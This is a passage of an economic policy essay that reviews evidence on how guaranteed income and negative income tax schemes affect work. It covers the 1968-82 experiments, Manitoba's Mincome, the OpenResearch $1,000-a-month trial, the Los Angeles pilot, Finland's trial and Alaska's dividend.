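A comparison of four versions of a $3,000 guarantee, all funded by the income tax, separates the effect of universality from the effect of the tax. One version was a UBI, and the other three phased out at different incomes. The poorest tenth of families gained about the same in all four, so including the rich did not take money from the poor. Middle-income families did best under the UBI and worst when the payment phased out at low incomes. The top 10 to 20 percent paid more under the UBI.

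The child allowance is the cheapest way to help poor children, because the present credit excludes so many of them. In 2026, families that owe little or no income tax can receive the credit only as 15 percent of their earnings above $2,500. Hughes (2026) calculated in *The Child Tax Credit Leaves Out Millions of Children in 2026* that, as a result, 99 percent of children in the poorest fifth of households get less than the full amount. He estimated that the American Family Act would now cost about $134 billion a year and give the poorest fifth of families with children an average of $4,900.

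The United States tried something close to this in 2021, when it expanded the child tax credit for one year. The Annie E. Casey Foundation (2025), a child welfare charity, reports that the expansion lifted about 3 million children out of poverty. Child poverty was 5 percent that year and 13 percent by 2024. Other pandemic aid also began and ended over this period, so the credit explains only part of the change.

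However, a child allowance gives nothing to a 55-year-old truck driver whose children have grown up, and he is close to the person Yang had in mind. Tlaib's latest proposal tries to cover both parents and adults without children at home. In November 2025 she rewrote the BOOST Act as a UBI of $250 a month for adults aged 19 to 67, with a 2.5 percent tax on a single person's income above $30,000. She paired it with a $469 monthly payment for each child and a $2,000 payment for each birth.

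People's Policy Project's *Rep. Tlaib's Economic Dignity for All Agenda Would Bring Economic Security* (2025) reports a simulation in which the three bills cut overall poverty by 42 percent and child poverty by two-thirds. Every tenth of households gained except the richest, and a single person would break even at an income of $150,000. But the package would cost $685 billion a year, and it has the same weakness as Yang's plan, in that it looks generous to nearly everyone partly because most of the money still has no source.

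### What it would take to fix the plan

The simplest fix is to raise the benefits that people keep by enough to cover the higher prices. Santens reported that Yang had suggested this. It would eliminate the mother's loss of $53 a month and should prevent most of the rise in deep child poverty. Non-citizens who receive neither the dividend nor benefits would still be worse off.

Another option is to pay the dividend on top of existing benefits instead of making people choose between them. The choice rule causes much of the problem, yet the UBI Center estimates that it saves only $151 billion a year, about 5 percent of the gross cost. A dividend of about $947 a month without the rule would cost the government the same as $1,000 a month with it.

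Santens opposed this because he thought it would weaken the incentive to work. He imagined a man named Tom who gets $750 a month in benefits and would lose them if he took a job paying $2,000. Today the job would make Tom $1,250 better off. If he had swapped his benefits for the dividend, he would gain $2,000. If he had both, he would again gain $1,250, but Santens considered this the worst case because Tom's income would rise by only 71 percent, compared with 167 percent today. The percentage is lower only because Tom starts with more money, though having more money may make him feel less need to take the job. Santens was right that the choice rule gives people who take the dividend a better reward for working than they have today.

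A payment for each child would avoid this problem because it need not shrink when a parent takes a job. If the mother in the median state kept her benefits and also received $550 a month for her two children, she would be about $450 a month better off after VAT. Hughes estimates that such a payment would cost $134 billion a year, which would add less than 4 percent to the gross cost of a $1,250 dividend.

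## What the negative income tax experiments of 1968 to 1982 found about work

Estimates of who would gain from a cash payment usually assume that people keep working as much as before. Between 1968 and 1982, the American and Canadian governments ran five experiments to test this assumption. Researchers paid some low-income families a negative income tax for several years and compared how much they worked with how much similar families worked without it.

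The first experiment began under the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran President Johnson's war on poverty. Harold Watts, who had sponsored the 1968 economists' statement, helped run it. Robert Levine, one of the officials responsible, recalled in a retrospective written with colleagues that the main political obstacle to a negative income tax was the belief that it would kill the incentive to work. Because the worry was that people with jobs would stop working, the researchers began with the working poor rather than people on welfare.

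Each experiment had a treatment group, which received the payments, and a control group, which did not but could still claim ordinary welfare. The researchers tried several plans at once. The table gives the American guarantees as a share of the poverty line.

| Experiment | Years | Families | Who could join | Guarantee | Phase-out rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania | 1968–72 | 1,357 | Low-income couples in declining cities | 50–125% | 30–70% |
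| Rural Iowa and North Carolina | 1969–73 | 809 | Low-income rural families, 85% of them couples | 50–100% | 30–70% |
| Gary, Indiana | 1971–74 | 1,780 | Black families, 59% of them headed by lone mothers | 77% or 101% | 40% or 60% |
| Seattle and Denver | 1971–82 | 4,800 | Couples and lone mothers with incomes up to 325% of the poverty line | 92–135% | 50% or 70%, or a rate that fell as income rose |
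| Manitoba, Canada ("Mincome") | 1974–79 | A random sample, plus the whole town of Dauphin | Any family in Dauphin; low-income families elsewhere | In Dauphin, 60% of Canada's low-income line | In Dauphin, 50% |

Most American families received payments for three years, but a quarter of those in Seattle and Denver had a five-year plan.

### How much less people worked

*The Work Response to a Guaranteed Income*, Burtless's survey for a 1986 conference, compares the results of the four American experiments. The table shows the change in hours worked per year.

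| Experiment | Husbands | Wives | Lone mothers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania | −21 (−1.2%) | −56 (−24.6%) | None enrolled |
| Rural | −56 (−2.8%) | −178 (−27.9%) | Too few to measure |
| Gary | −114 (−6.5%) | +14 (+5.0%) | −112 (−30.0%) |
| Seattle and Denver | −164 (−8.8%) | −128 (−17.9%) | −144 (−14.0%) |
| Weighted average | −119 (−7.0%) | −93 (−17.0%) | −133 (−17.0%) |

People often quote the bottom row as "7 percent for men and 17 percent for women". These numbers are the average difference in reported hours between families on any of the plans and families in the control group, with more weight on the larger experiments. They do not mean that 17 percent of women stopped working. The baseline is the American welfare system of the early 1970s, not a country without aid.

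Wives reduced their work by a larger percentage than husbands did, but by fewer hours. Wives in these families worked only about 550 hours a year on average, so a cut of 93 hours was a large share. Husbands cut 119 hours, or nearly three full-time weeks.

In Gary, Seattle and Denver, most of the reduction in work came from people spending longer between jobs or out of the workforce. People who had a job worked almost as many hours a week as before. Watts remembered some men in the New Jersey experiment cutting their hours from about 65 a week to 60, but he didn't remember anyone taking the money and leaving work for three years.

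Robinson Hollister, another of the original researchers, reported that whole families worked about 35 hours a week between them and cut this by 13 percent, or four and a half hours. The main earner, the second earner and a third earner, usually an older child, each accounted for a third of the cut. Some of the young people were in school instead, since the New Jersey payments made teenagers more likely to continue their education. Andrew Yang was therefore right that teenagers worked less, but wrong to say that only they and new mothers did.

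The reductions in work were largest in Seattle and Denver, where the average guarantee was about 115 percent of the poverty line. Couples there received $2,700 a year more in payments than the control group, in 1985 dollars, but earned almost $1,800 less. Their income rose by only about $900, so taxpayers spent about $3 for each $1 increase. Robert Hall, a Stanford economist who commented on the survey, thought such ratios exaggerate the problem because the net cost of a negative income tax is small compared with what people earn. He preferred to express the lost earnings as a share of total earnings, which was 6.4 percent for husbands in Seattle and Denver.

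### Separating the income effect from the substitution effect

The researchers tested several plans to tell whether people worked less because they had more money or because an extra hour paid less. Suppose two cashiers earn the same wage and face the same 50 percent phase-out rate, but one has a guarantee $2,000 higher. An extra hour of work adds the same amount to each cashier's income, so if the one with the higher guarantee works less, the likely reason is having more money, which is called the income effect.

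A difference in phase-out rates is harder to interpret, because it changes the payment as well as the reward for an extra hour. Analysts therefore used an equation of this form:

change in hours = a × (change in take-home pay per hour) + b × (change in income at the old hours)

In Burtless's weighted average for men, a 10 percent cut in take-home pay per hour reduces hours worked by 0.9 percent (the substitution effect), and a payment worth 10 percent of a man's earnings reduces them by 1.1 percent (the income effect).

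Suppose a man's payment is worth 20 percent of his earnings and his phase-out rate is 50 percent. Ignoring other taxes, the lower reward for work cuts his hours by about 4.5 percent and the extra money cuts them by about 2.3 percent. The total of 6.8 percent is close to the 7 percent that the researchers measured. A UBI of the same size would cut his hours by only about 2.3 percent, before counting the effect of the tax that paid for it.

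The income and substitution effects were much smaller than economists had expected. Earlier studies, which compared people with different wages, had estimated both effects for men to be about three times higher, and the substitution effect for women to be higher still. Hall thought those studies were wrong because people with higher wages may also like working more.

The split between the income and substitution effects is less certain than the total effect. To stretch the budget, the designers put more of the poorest families on the least generous plans and more of the better-off families on the most generous ones. In Seattle and Denver, men on the lowest guarantee with a 50 percent rate cut their earnings by $962, while men on the highest guarantee with the same rate cut theirs by $592. An income effect would produce the opposite pattern. But 96 percent of the first group had earned less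 than $7,000 before the experiment, compared with 26 percent of the second. After an adjustment for this difference, the men on the low guarantee earned $753 more and the men on the high guarantee earned $1,994 less. Both adjusted figures are very imprecise because they depend on a small number of men in each income group.

Orley Ashenfelter of Princeton, the other economist who commented on the labour survey, noted that simple comparisons in the final Seattle and Denver report showed no clear link between how much people reduced their work and either the plan's generosity or its phase-out rate. He suspected that the published estimates mostly reflected the analysts' prior beliefs.

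### Recipients and the whole workforce

Two groups of analysts used the Seattle and Denver results to predict what a national negative income tax would do if it replaced cash welfare and food stamps. Both assumed a guarantee at the poverty line for families headed by couples or single mothers. The ranges reflect differences between their estimates.

| | 50% phase-out | 70% phase-out |
|---|---|---|
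| Change in hours, couples who receive payments | −10% | −11% to −21% |
| Change in hours, all couples | −3.4% to −3.5% | −0.9% to −1.5% |
| Share of families who receive payments | 43% | 19–20% |
| Added yearly cost, 1985 dollars | $56–61 billion | $15–26 billion |

The higher phase-out rate discourages work more among recipients but reduces total work less, because its lower break-even point leaves far fewer people in the scheme. Friedman worried about the rate that poor people face, but a government that also cares about total output has a reason to set it higher than he wanted.

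These predictions leave out how taxpayers would respond to higher taxes, since none of the experiments taxed anyone to fund the payments. In one simulation that Burtless cites, taxpayers worked slightly more to make up for their lost income, enough to outweigh the fall in work among recipients. He advised caution because the simulation applied the behaviour of low-income families to people who earn much more.

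### The flaws, and the direction of the errors

Some families dropped out of the experiments. The philosopher Karl Widerquist, in *The Negative Income Tax experiments of the 1970s* (2024), reports that the treatment group in New Jersey and Pennsylvania shrank from 1,216 people to 983. A family that found better-paid work would have received little or nothing, and might have stopped filling in the forms. If many such families left, the remaining ones would work less on average than the original group, and the results would overstate the fall in work. The results could instead understate the fall if people who had given up work were harder to trace.

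Under-reported earnings also exaggerated the effect. Families in the treatment group received more money if they reported earning less, which gave them a motive to under-report that the control group lacked. Researchers checked the reports against unemployment insurance records in two of the experiments. In Gary, the records showed no fall in earnings and a much smaller fall in employment. In Seattle and Denver, they confirmed most of the reduction in earnings for husbands and lone mothers but showed almost none for wives.

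Burtless replied that hidden earnings cost taxpayers as much as lost earnings do. Ashenfelter thought a real programme would use government records and so could avoid much of the problem. In the 1980s those records arrived up to 18 months late, which was too slow for monthly payments.

The payments were also temporary, which affects the results in both directions. The experiments may have understated the effect of a permanent programme, because a person who expects $1,000 a year for life is richer than one who expects it for three years, and so has more reason to cut back on work. A permanent programme would also give people more time to change how they live. But the experiments may have overstated the effect for the reason Watts gave when he compared a three-year experiment to a sale on laundry soap. People lost less income by taking time off during the experiment, so they had a reason to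 take it then.

Among Seattle and Denver families on five-year plans, the reductions in hours worked peaked at 13 percent for husbands, 27 percent for wives and 32 percent for lone mothers. The husbands' reduction was about twice the second-year reduction among husbands on three-year plans. Martin Anderson, who had opposed Nixon's plan from inside the White House, and Charles Murray both argued that the experiments greatly understated the long-run fall in work. Burtless agreed that they understated it, but by no more than a third for a modest plan.

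Random assignment may have failed in Seattle and Gary. *Welfare versus Work under a Negative Income Tax* (Riddell and Riddell, 2021) compares the treatment and control groups before payments began. In Seattle, lone mothers in the treatment group were already working less and were more often on welfare than those in the control group. In Gary the imbalance ran the other way, with welfare receipt about 11 percentage points lower among the mothers chosen for payments. Each city's main industry was in a slump as the experiment started, and in Seattle the two groups had enrolled at different times. The 17 percent figure for lone mothers comes entirely from Gary, Seattle and Denver, so it is now hard to trust.

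Finally, the American samples were small and scattered. Employers barely notice if a few hundred families in a city work less, but if millions did, employers might raise wages to fill the gaps, which would draw some people back to work, or people outside the scheme might take the jobs. In either case, the experiments would have overstated the national fall in work. A scattered sample also hides social influence, which may have led the experiments to understate the fall. A man whose neighbours all go to work may feel awkward staying at home, but in a national scheme some of his neighbours would be home too.

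### Newer estimates

Riddell and Riddell found that the effect on lone mothers depended on whether they had been working or on welfare beforehand. In Denver, those who already had jobs cut their hours by around 10 percent, while those who had been on welfare increased theirs by around 35 percent, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. In Manitoba, mothers who had been on welfare became about 14 percentage points more likely to have a job and worked 210 more hours a year.

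This is what Friedman's argument predicts. Manitoba's welfare rules took away almost all of a mother's extra earnings, and US federal rules took away two-thirds, so a 50 percent rate made work pay better. The gain would probably be smaller today, because the earned income tax credit already rewards lone mothers for taking a job.

For couples, the newer evidence points to a larger fall in work. *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments?* (Riddell and Riddell, 2025) uses the paper records of Mincome to enlarge its usable sample by about 65 percent. It also restores families that the original New Jersey analysts had left out, about half the households.

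| | Women's employment | Women's hours | Men's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | −21% to −22% | −21% to −22% | −6% to −10% |
| New Jersey experiment and Manitoba | −17% to −26% | −32% to −36% | −6% to −10% in Pennsylvania and Manitoba |

Most recent reviews had concluded that the payments had little or no reliable effect on work outside Seattle and Denver. These results bring the New Jersey and Manitoba experiments in line with Denver. They are the best available estimates for couples, although they still rely on what families reported. They come from a negative income tax with a substantial phase-out rate, so a UBI with a lower tax rate could have a smaller effect.

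### Dauphin, where everyone was eligible

Unlike the American experiments, Mincome let every family in one town join. The town was Dauphin, a small farming community in western Manitoba. Only about a third of its families had incomes low enough to receive payments, many of them small. But neighbours, friends and employers all knew about the offer, so researchers could observe how people behave when a guaranteed income is available to everyone around them.

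Calnitsky and Latner (2014) estimated that participation in the labour market fell by 11.3 percentage points in Dauphin. They attributed nearly 30 percent of this, or a little over 3 points, to social context, meaning that people were also reacting to what others in the town did. A scattered sample would have missed that part. The evidence is also weaker than evidence from a lottery because Dauphin was a single town, and anything else that changed there at the time could affect the comparison. The town was also too small to show what would happen to wages across a country.

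Dauphin is better known for its hospital records. The governments ended Mincome without paying for a final report, and nobody analysed the town's data for decades. In *The Town with No Poverty*, Forget (2011) matched each resident with three similar people elsewhere in Manitoba. Hospital stays fell by 8.5 percent relative to the matched group, especially stays for accidents, injuries and mental health. She suggested that the guarantee reduced stress even for people who never drew on it.

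Green (2021), in *A Reanalysis of 'The Town with No Poverty'*, used the same figures and reached the opposite conclusion. Dauphin's residents had gone to hospital more often than the matched group at the start of the 1970s, but the gap was already closing before payments began and kept closing for seven years after they stopped. The largest drops came in the first year after the experiment and between 1981 and 1982, when the income guarantee was no longer in place. Forget's calculation had counted all seven years after the experiment as if the payments were continuing.

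After allowing for the long-term trend and counting only the years of payments, Green found that hospital use was about 5 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. He thought people might have used the money to take time off for treatment they had postponed, which could be good for their health but would not save the government money. Forget had found no effect on birthweight, a more direct measure of health.

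Green's account is more convincing because the payments could not have caused a decline that began before them. The Dauphin results therefore do not support the health care savings that Yang's campaign counted on.

### Congress and the divorce finding

The results became a political matter before the experiments were over. In 1970 the Nixon administration pressed researchers for early findings to support its Family Assistance Plan, and opponents called the findings premature. A larger dispute over the results came in the late 1970s, when Congress was considering President Jimmy Carter's Program for Better Jobs and Income, which combined cash payments with guaranteed public jobs.

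By then, sociologists working on the Seattle and Denver data had reported that the rate of marital breakup was higher in the treatment group than in the control group, by 57 percent among black families and 53 percent among white families. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a senator who had championed Nixon's plan, withdrew his support for a guaranteed income. Hollister thought the finding did a great deal to kill Carter's plan.

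The largest increase in marital break-ups was among families with the lowest guarantees. This was odd, because if a guaranteed income led to divorce by making it easier for a wife to leave, the most generous plans should have broken up the most marriages. The economist Glen Cain reanalysed the data in the 1980s and found essentially no effect. The sociologists published a rebuttal beside his article in 1990, but the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's *Lessons from the Income Maintenance Experiments* had already concluded that the reworked data gave no consistent and reliable support for a large increase in break-ups.

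Riddell and Riddell (2025) have since traced the entire divorce finding to Seattle, where the treatment and control groups differed before the experiment began. They found no effect on divorce in Denver or Manitoba. The finding, which did more than any other to turn Congress against a guaranteed income, therefore probably resulted from how families entered the Seattle experiment.

Widerquist argued that both sides misread the evidence on work. The researchers had expected people to work less and were pleased that the fall was small enough to keep the programme affordable, but many newspapers treated any fall as a defeat for the idea. Supporters have made the opposite mistake, as when one magazine article called Mincome "a staggering success" because hours fell by only 1 percent for men, 3 percent for married women and 5 percent for unmarried women. Those figures come from the first published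 estimates, by Hum and Simpson in *Economic Response to a Guaranteed Annual Income*. Riddell and Riddell could not reproduce the estimates and now consider them invalid because of errors and gaps in the data.

Widerquist's deeper complaint was that the argument was about a side effect. The payments were meant to make poor people better off, and the researchers collected some evidence on whether they did. According to Hollister, children in the poorest families in rural North Carolina attended school more often and got higher test scores. In Gary, fewer babies in the groups most at risk had a low birthweight. More families bought homes in New Jersey and in the rural experiment.

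In the newly recovered Mincome records, couples on the payments reported being happier and more satisfied with their marriages, and women reported 27 percent more satisfaction with how the couple shared the housework. These women also worked about a third fewer paid hours, so some of the improvement may have come from having more time rather than more money.

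## What cash trials since 2017 have found about work

Unlike the experiments of the 1970s, most trials since 2017 have paid a flat sum that does not shrink as people earn, so they measure only the income effect. That makes them a closer test of Andrew Yang's plan. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, a review for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, Corinth and Mayhew (2026) counted 122 such pilots in the United States. Together they paid $481 million to about 41,000 people, but only 30 pilots chose recipients by lottery and published results on employment.

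### The OpenResearch trial

One of the 30 paid the amount Yang proposed. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month with no conditions, and a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. The non-profit research group OpenResearch organised the trial, and Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, helped to fund it. According to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*, the project grew out of Altman's belief that AI might make some form of basic income necessary.

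*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, last revised January 2026) reports the main results. Participants were 21 to 40 years old, lived in and around Dallas and Chicago or in nearby rural counties, and had household incomes below three times the poverty line in 2019. Average household income was about $29,900 a year, so $1,000 a month raised it by 40 percent. Before the payments began, 58 percent of participants had a job, 57 percent lived with children and about 20 percent had a degree.

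The trial avoided the worst flaws of the earlier experiments. People agreed to take part after a letter offered them "$50 or more" a month, and they received $50 a month for a while before a lottery decided who would get $1,000, so those likely to lose interest could drop out before the lottery. Vivalt and colleagues reached 96 percent of participants for the final survey. For about two-thirds of the sample, they also obtained the earnings reports that employers send to state unemployment insurance agencies. Because the payment did not depend on earnings, participants had no need to hide a job to keep it.

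The table gives the main results. The last column is a 95 percent confidence interval, calculated as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It shows the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| Outcome | Control group | Effect of the payment | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a job, surveys and employers' records combined | 63% | −4.1 points | −7.4 to −0.8 |
| Has a job, surveys only | 74% | −2.3 points | −4.7 to +0.1 |
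| Has a job, employers' records only | 61% | −6.6 points | −10.5 to −2.7 |
| Hours worked a week, recipient | 30.3 | −1.3 | −2.5 to −0.1 |
| Hours worked a week, whole household | 48.2 | −2.4 | −4.2 to −0.6 |
| Yearly wages and salary, recipient | $22,000 | −$1,600 | −$3,400 to +$200 |
| Yearly household income, without the payment | $48,200 | −$4,300 | −$6,300 to −$2,300 |

People still often quote the first version of the paper, from July 2024, which put the fall in participation at 2.0 percentage points. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted that version's summary in *The employment effects of a guaranteed income* (2024). The researchers now prefer an estimate of 4.1 points, which combines the surveys with employers' records. The records leave out gig and contract work, so people moving into such jobs could explain part of the gap between the two sources, but Vivalt and colleagues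 found no sign of that in the surveys.

Most of the reduction came from people being out of work rather than working shorter hours in the same job. Recipients mainly left or went without a main job, rather than dropping a second one. Their periods out of work lasted 0.8 months longer on average than the control group's 7.8 months. Many low-paid jobs offer little choice of hours, and 44 percent of participants with jobs had said at the start that they would like to work more or less than they did.

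The effect grew during the second and third years, then seemed to shrink as the payments neared their end and recipients looked harder for work. After the payments stopped, recipients were still less likely than controls to be in work, according to employers' records, but the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

Work appeared to fall more among people in their twenties, people without a degree and people whose income had been above the poverty line. These comparisons use smaller groups, so they are less reliable than the averages for the whole sample.

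### Work lost per dollar given

Recipients got $950 a month more than the control group, or $11,400 a year. Dividing the lost income and hours by that amount gives the loss per dollar.

| | Recipient | Whole household |
|---|---|---|
| Income lost in a year | $1,800 | $3,200 |
| Income lost per dollar given (÷ 11,400) | 16 cents | 28 cents |
| Hours lost in a week | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Hours lost in a year (× 52) | 68 | 125 |
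| Hours lost per $1,000 given (÷ 11.4) | 6 | 11 |

The $1,800 fall in participants' own income consists of a $1,600 fall in wages and small falls in other kinds of income. When participants gave a single number for their own income, the fall came to $2,400, a third more than the $1,800 that the researchers trust. They therefore scaled down the reported fall in household income in the same proportion, from $4,300 to $3,200. Without this adjustment, the estimated household loss would be 38 cents per dollar.

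The hours are uncertain too. The interval for a recipient's own hours runs from almost no loss per $1,000 to more than 11 hours.

On the preferred figures, households in the OpenResearch trial ended up 72 cents better off for each dollar they received. In Seattle and Denver in the 1970s, couples ended up only about 33 cents better off, partly because their payments shrank as their earnings rose, which gave them a second reason to work less. The effect of the extra income alone was quite similar in the old and new trials. Burtless estimated that a payment worth 10 percent of earnings cuts men's hours by 1.1 percent. The OpenResearch payment was worth about 35 percent of average earnings, which implies a fall of 3.9 percent. Recipients cut their hours by 4.3 percent, although most of them were women.

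About half of the lost income belonged to other people in the household. In a follow-up published in August 2026, *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics*, Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues estimated that these people's income fell by about $1,700 a year. Partners were less likely to be promoted or move to a better job, while other household members were more likely to be in education or training, which may later make up for some of the lost income. A pilot that collects data only on recipients' own jobs would miss these effects.

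Lower earnings also reduce tax revenue. Vivalt and colleagues estimate that the government would lose only about 4 cents for each dollar paid out, because people on low incomes pay little beyond payroll tax. The loss would be larger under a plan that raised tax rates to pay for the cash.

### What people did with the time and the money

Participants' 24-hour diaries, kept on a phone app, showed a fall of about 1.4 hours of work a week, close to the survey figure. Most of the freed time went to leisure and to travel other than commuting. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise, looking for work or self-improvement.

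Yang expected a guaranteed income to let people hold out for better jobs. Recipients were more likely to have applied for a job, but they sent about 0.8 fewer applications in three months than the control group, which sent 5.5. The researchers compared 35 measures of job quality, including pay, benefits, security and treatment at work, and found that recipients' jobs were no better. Hourly pay was 13 cents lower on average, and the researchers could rule out a gain of more than 58 cents. But the trial doesn't test Yang's claim that employers would have to pay more if every worker had the money, because only 1,000 people across two regions received it, too few to give employers a reason to improve their offers.

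Recipients became more interested in starting a business and more willing to take financial risks, but few acted on that interest. The estimated effect on business activity was close to zero, although the data are consistent with an increase of up to 2.5 percentage points and the estimate rose over time. The businesses people started were small, such as printing T-shirts or running a vending machine.

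Recipients spent most of the cash on everyday purchases. In surveys, households reported spending $284 more a month (interval about $190 to $380), though people tend to under-report what they buy. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* (Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found the largest spending increases on housing, food and cars. Recipients built up slightly more savings but also more debt, so their net worth hardly changed.

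*Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients had less stress and hunger in the first year, but these gains faded by the second. Surveys and blood tests showed no change in physical health, and the study ruled out even very small improvements. Recipients used hospitals and emergency departments more, whereas Yang's campaign had counted on savings in health care. Some of the extra care may have been overdue and worthwhile, but it would add to public spending.

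Parents spent more on their children and supervised them more closely, but the cash had no effect on most school results. Recipients were happier in the first year, but not afterwards.

### Yang's claim that only mothers and students cut back

Recipients in the OpenResearch trial worked less than the control group, even though the trial enrolled no teenagers. They did not have more children or spend more time on childcare. Younger recipients may have studied a little more, but the difference was not statistically significant and explains little of the fall in work.

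Another trial, Baby's First Years, paid 400 low-income mothers in four cities $333 a month and 600 others $20 a month, starting soon after they gave birth. Vivalt and colleagues report that its evaluators found no effect on the mothers' employment. The larger payment was a third of what Yang proposed and might not have been enough for mothers to stay at home.

Yang was closer to the truth about the size of the effect, which was far from a mass exit from work. For every hundred people who got $1,000 a month, about four fewer had a job, and hours worked fell by about 4%. But the drop in employment contradicts the projection his campaign cited, that a basic income would bring more than 4 million people into the workforce.

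### Los Angeles, and why advocates read the pilots differently

The largest of the 30 randomised pilots was in Los Angeles. More than 50,000 people applied in ten days. Starting in January 2022, the city paid 3,202 of them $1,000 a month for a year and used another 4,992 as a control group. All the participants were poor and had a child or were expecting one, and their average income was about $14,500.

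Kim, Castro and colleagues (2024), in *The American Guaranteed Income Studies*, reported that recipients were more likely than the control group to have found full-time work rather than be out of work and not looking. Corinth and Mayhew, using the same report, calculated that the share of recipients with any job fell by about 4 points relative to the control group. Both findings can be true because the first compares full-time workers only with people who are out of work and not looking, and leaves out part-time workers and active job seekers. If some mothers move from not looking to full-time work while a larger number give up part-time jobs, the first measure improves even though total employment falls.

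Neither result is very secure, because 55 percent of the original sample dropped out. People who keep answering surveys may differ from those who stop, and that difference may not be the same for recipients and the control group.

Small samples are a bigger problem across the pilots as a whole. The 30 randomised pilots that Corinth and Mayhew compared had an average effect on employment of +0.8 percentage points, but individual results ranged from −18.9 to +20.0. The median pilot had 151 recipients and the median control group had 175 people. If about half of each group has a job, chance alone can produce a difference of 11 points in either direction. A pilot of that size could not reliably detect an effect the size of the one OpenResearch found.

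The four largest of the 30 agree better with each other.

| Pilot | Monthly payment | Length | Recipients | Effect on employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | $1,000 | 12 months | 3,202 | −4 points |
| Chelsea, Massachusetts | $400 | 9 months | 1,067 | +0.2 points |
| OpenResearch | $1,000 | 36 months | 1,000 | −4.1 points |
| Compton, California | About $450 | 2 years | 695 | −5 points |

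The trials' average effect is −3.2 points. The trial with no effect was also the shortest and among the least generous, though Compton's payment was hardly larger.

*Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a memo from Economic Security Project, an advocacy group that has funded such pilots, reviewed more than 40 of them and concluded instead that cash "strengthens—not undermines—employment". It counted studies without random assignment and participants' own accounts alongside the randomised trials. As the labour market recovered from the pandemic, jobs that people would have found anyway would tend to look like an effect of the cash in a study without a proper control group. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* shows how large that error could be. During its trial, employment rose from 58 to 72 percent among recipients, but from 59 to 74 percent in the control group.

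### The Bay Area programmes

Recent programmes in the San Francisco Bay Area, partly funded by Google, paid roughly $1,300 a month for a year, close to the $1,250 that would match the Freedom Dividend's buying power today. In Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026), Eli Tan, a *New York Times* reporter who followed some of the recipients, described a Ms Weeks, who had a toddler and attended a community college in Santa Cruz. Two months into the payments, her grandfather died, and her mother and sister, who had lived with him, moved in with her. The money helped her support all four of them. Other recipients took their children to an amusement park for the first time, or ordered whatever they liked at a restaurant.

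Tan said that such things made "all the difference" to people but would not appear in economic data. He gave no employment figures, and a few families' stories are no substitute for them. But the stories suggest why recipients might value the money highly in a year when the researchers' indices hardly change.

### Finland and the welfare trap

In 2017 and 2018, Finland paid a basic income to 2,000 people who had been receiving unemployment benefits. Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2022), in *Removing welfare traps*, explain that the basic income was the same size as the minimum benefit it replaced. So people who stayed out of work were no richer, but those who found a job could keep the money. Recipients also no longer had to look for work.

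For a person taking a job that paid €2,000 a month, the share of pay lost to tax and withdrawn benefits fell from 66 to 43 percent, which raised the gain from working from €680 to €1,140 a month.

In Finland's trial, days in employment did not change significantly in the first year. EconPol's *Basic Income Has Small Effect on Employment in Finland* quotes Hämäläinen as saying they were somewhat higher in the second. The VATT institute, where two of the researchers worked, pointed out that the trial improved incentives more than any realistic national policy could, because a national policy would need higher taxes.

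The Finnish result counts against one of Yang's main arguments, that people on benefits stay out of work because they would lose the benefits if they took a job. Incentives can matter, as the earned income tax credit has drawn many American single mothers into jobs, but Finland's unemployed may have lacked the skills, the health or a nearby employer. The result also counts against the fear that people will stop trying to find work once the government stops making them, since participation in employment services stayed high after the obligation ended.

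The trial says nothing about people quitting, because nobody in it had a steady job to quit.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska's oil dividend, which was $1,606 in 2019, is the only lasting universal payment in the United States. Corinth and Mayhew report that a 2022 study by Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that it had around zero effect on employment. A 2018 study by Robert Feinberg and Daniel Kuehn found a modest fall in work. Relative to the size of the payment, the response was about as strong as in the large recent pilots.

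Local spending may explain why employment held up in Jones and Marinescu's study. When every household in a town receives a cheque, some of the money goes to restaurants, garages and hairdressers. These businesses need more staff, and the new jobs can offset the hours that other people stop working. A trial that pays a few hundred people in a large city is too small to have this effect.

The offset would probably be weaker under a national plan. Alaska's money comes from oil, so it adds to what residents can spend without taking anything from them. A VAT that paid for the whole cheque would take as much in total as the cheque gave, so shops would gain business only to the extent that the people who came out ahead spent more of the money than the people who lost it would have.

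The dividend is also too small to show much about the effect of larger payments. At OpenResearch's rate of a 4.1-point fall in employment for $11,400 a year, $1,606 would lower employment by about 0.6 points. An effect that small is hard to tell apart from zero in one state's figures, so Jones and Marinescu's result is compatible with a sizeable fall in work under a payment seven times as large.

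### What no trial can show

A temporary payment is worth less than a permanent one. A person who will get $12,000 a year for life can retire earlier or choose an easier career, neither of which makes sense with only three years of payments. Corinth and Mayhew cite research on American lottery winners, whose earnings fell by 52 cents for each extra dollar of income from their winnings, although lottery winners tend to be better off than the trial's participants. The 1970s experiments temporarily reduced the income people lost by working less, which tended to exaggerate the effect of a permanent program. A flat payment doesn't do that, so the OpenResearch figures probably understate how much a permanent dividend would reduce work.

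The trials may not understate the effect of permanent payments on work by much, however. Vivalt and colleagues calculate that someone who spread three years of payments evenly over a lifetime would save about 90 percent of the money and spend only about $95 more a month. Recipients instead spent most of it as it came, or used it to work less. They treated it much like regular income, so making it permanent might change their behaviour less than standard theory predicts.

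Paying everyone could reduce work by more or less than a trial does. A trial with scattered recipients misses the influence of neighbours, which seemed to account for part of the fall in work in Dauphin. Some OpenResearch recipients came to see work as more important, which hints at the opposite effect but tells us little about a whole country on the dividend. Employers competing for scarcer workers would also raise pay, which would limit the fall. The OpenResearch sample included nobody over 40 when it began, so it can't show how many 60-year-olds would stop working early. Paying everyone would probably reduce work somewhat more than the trial did, but this is the least certain of the adjustments.

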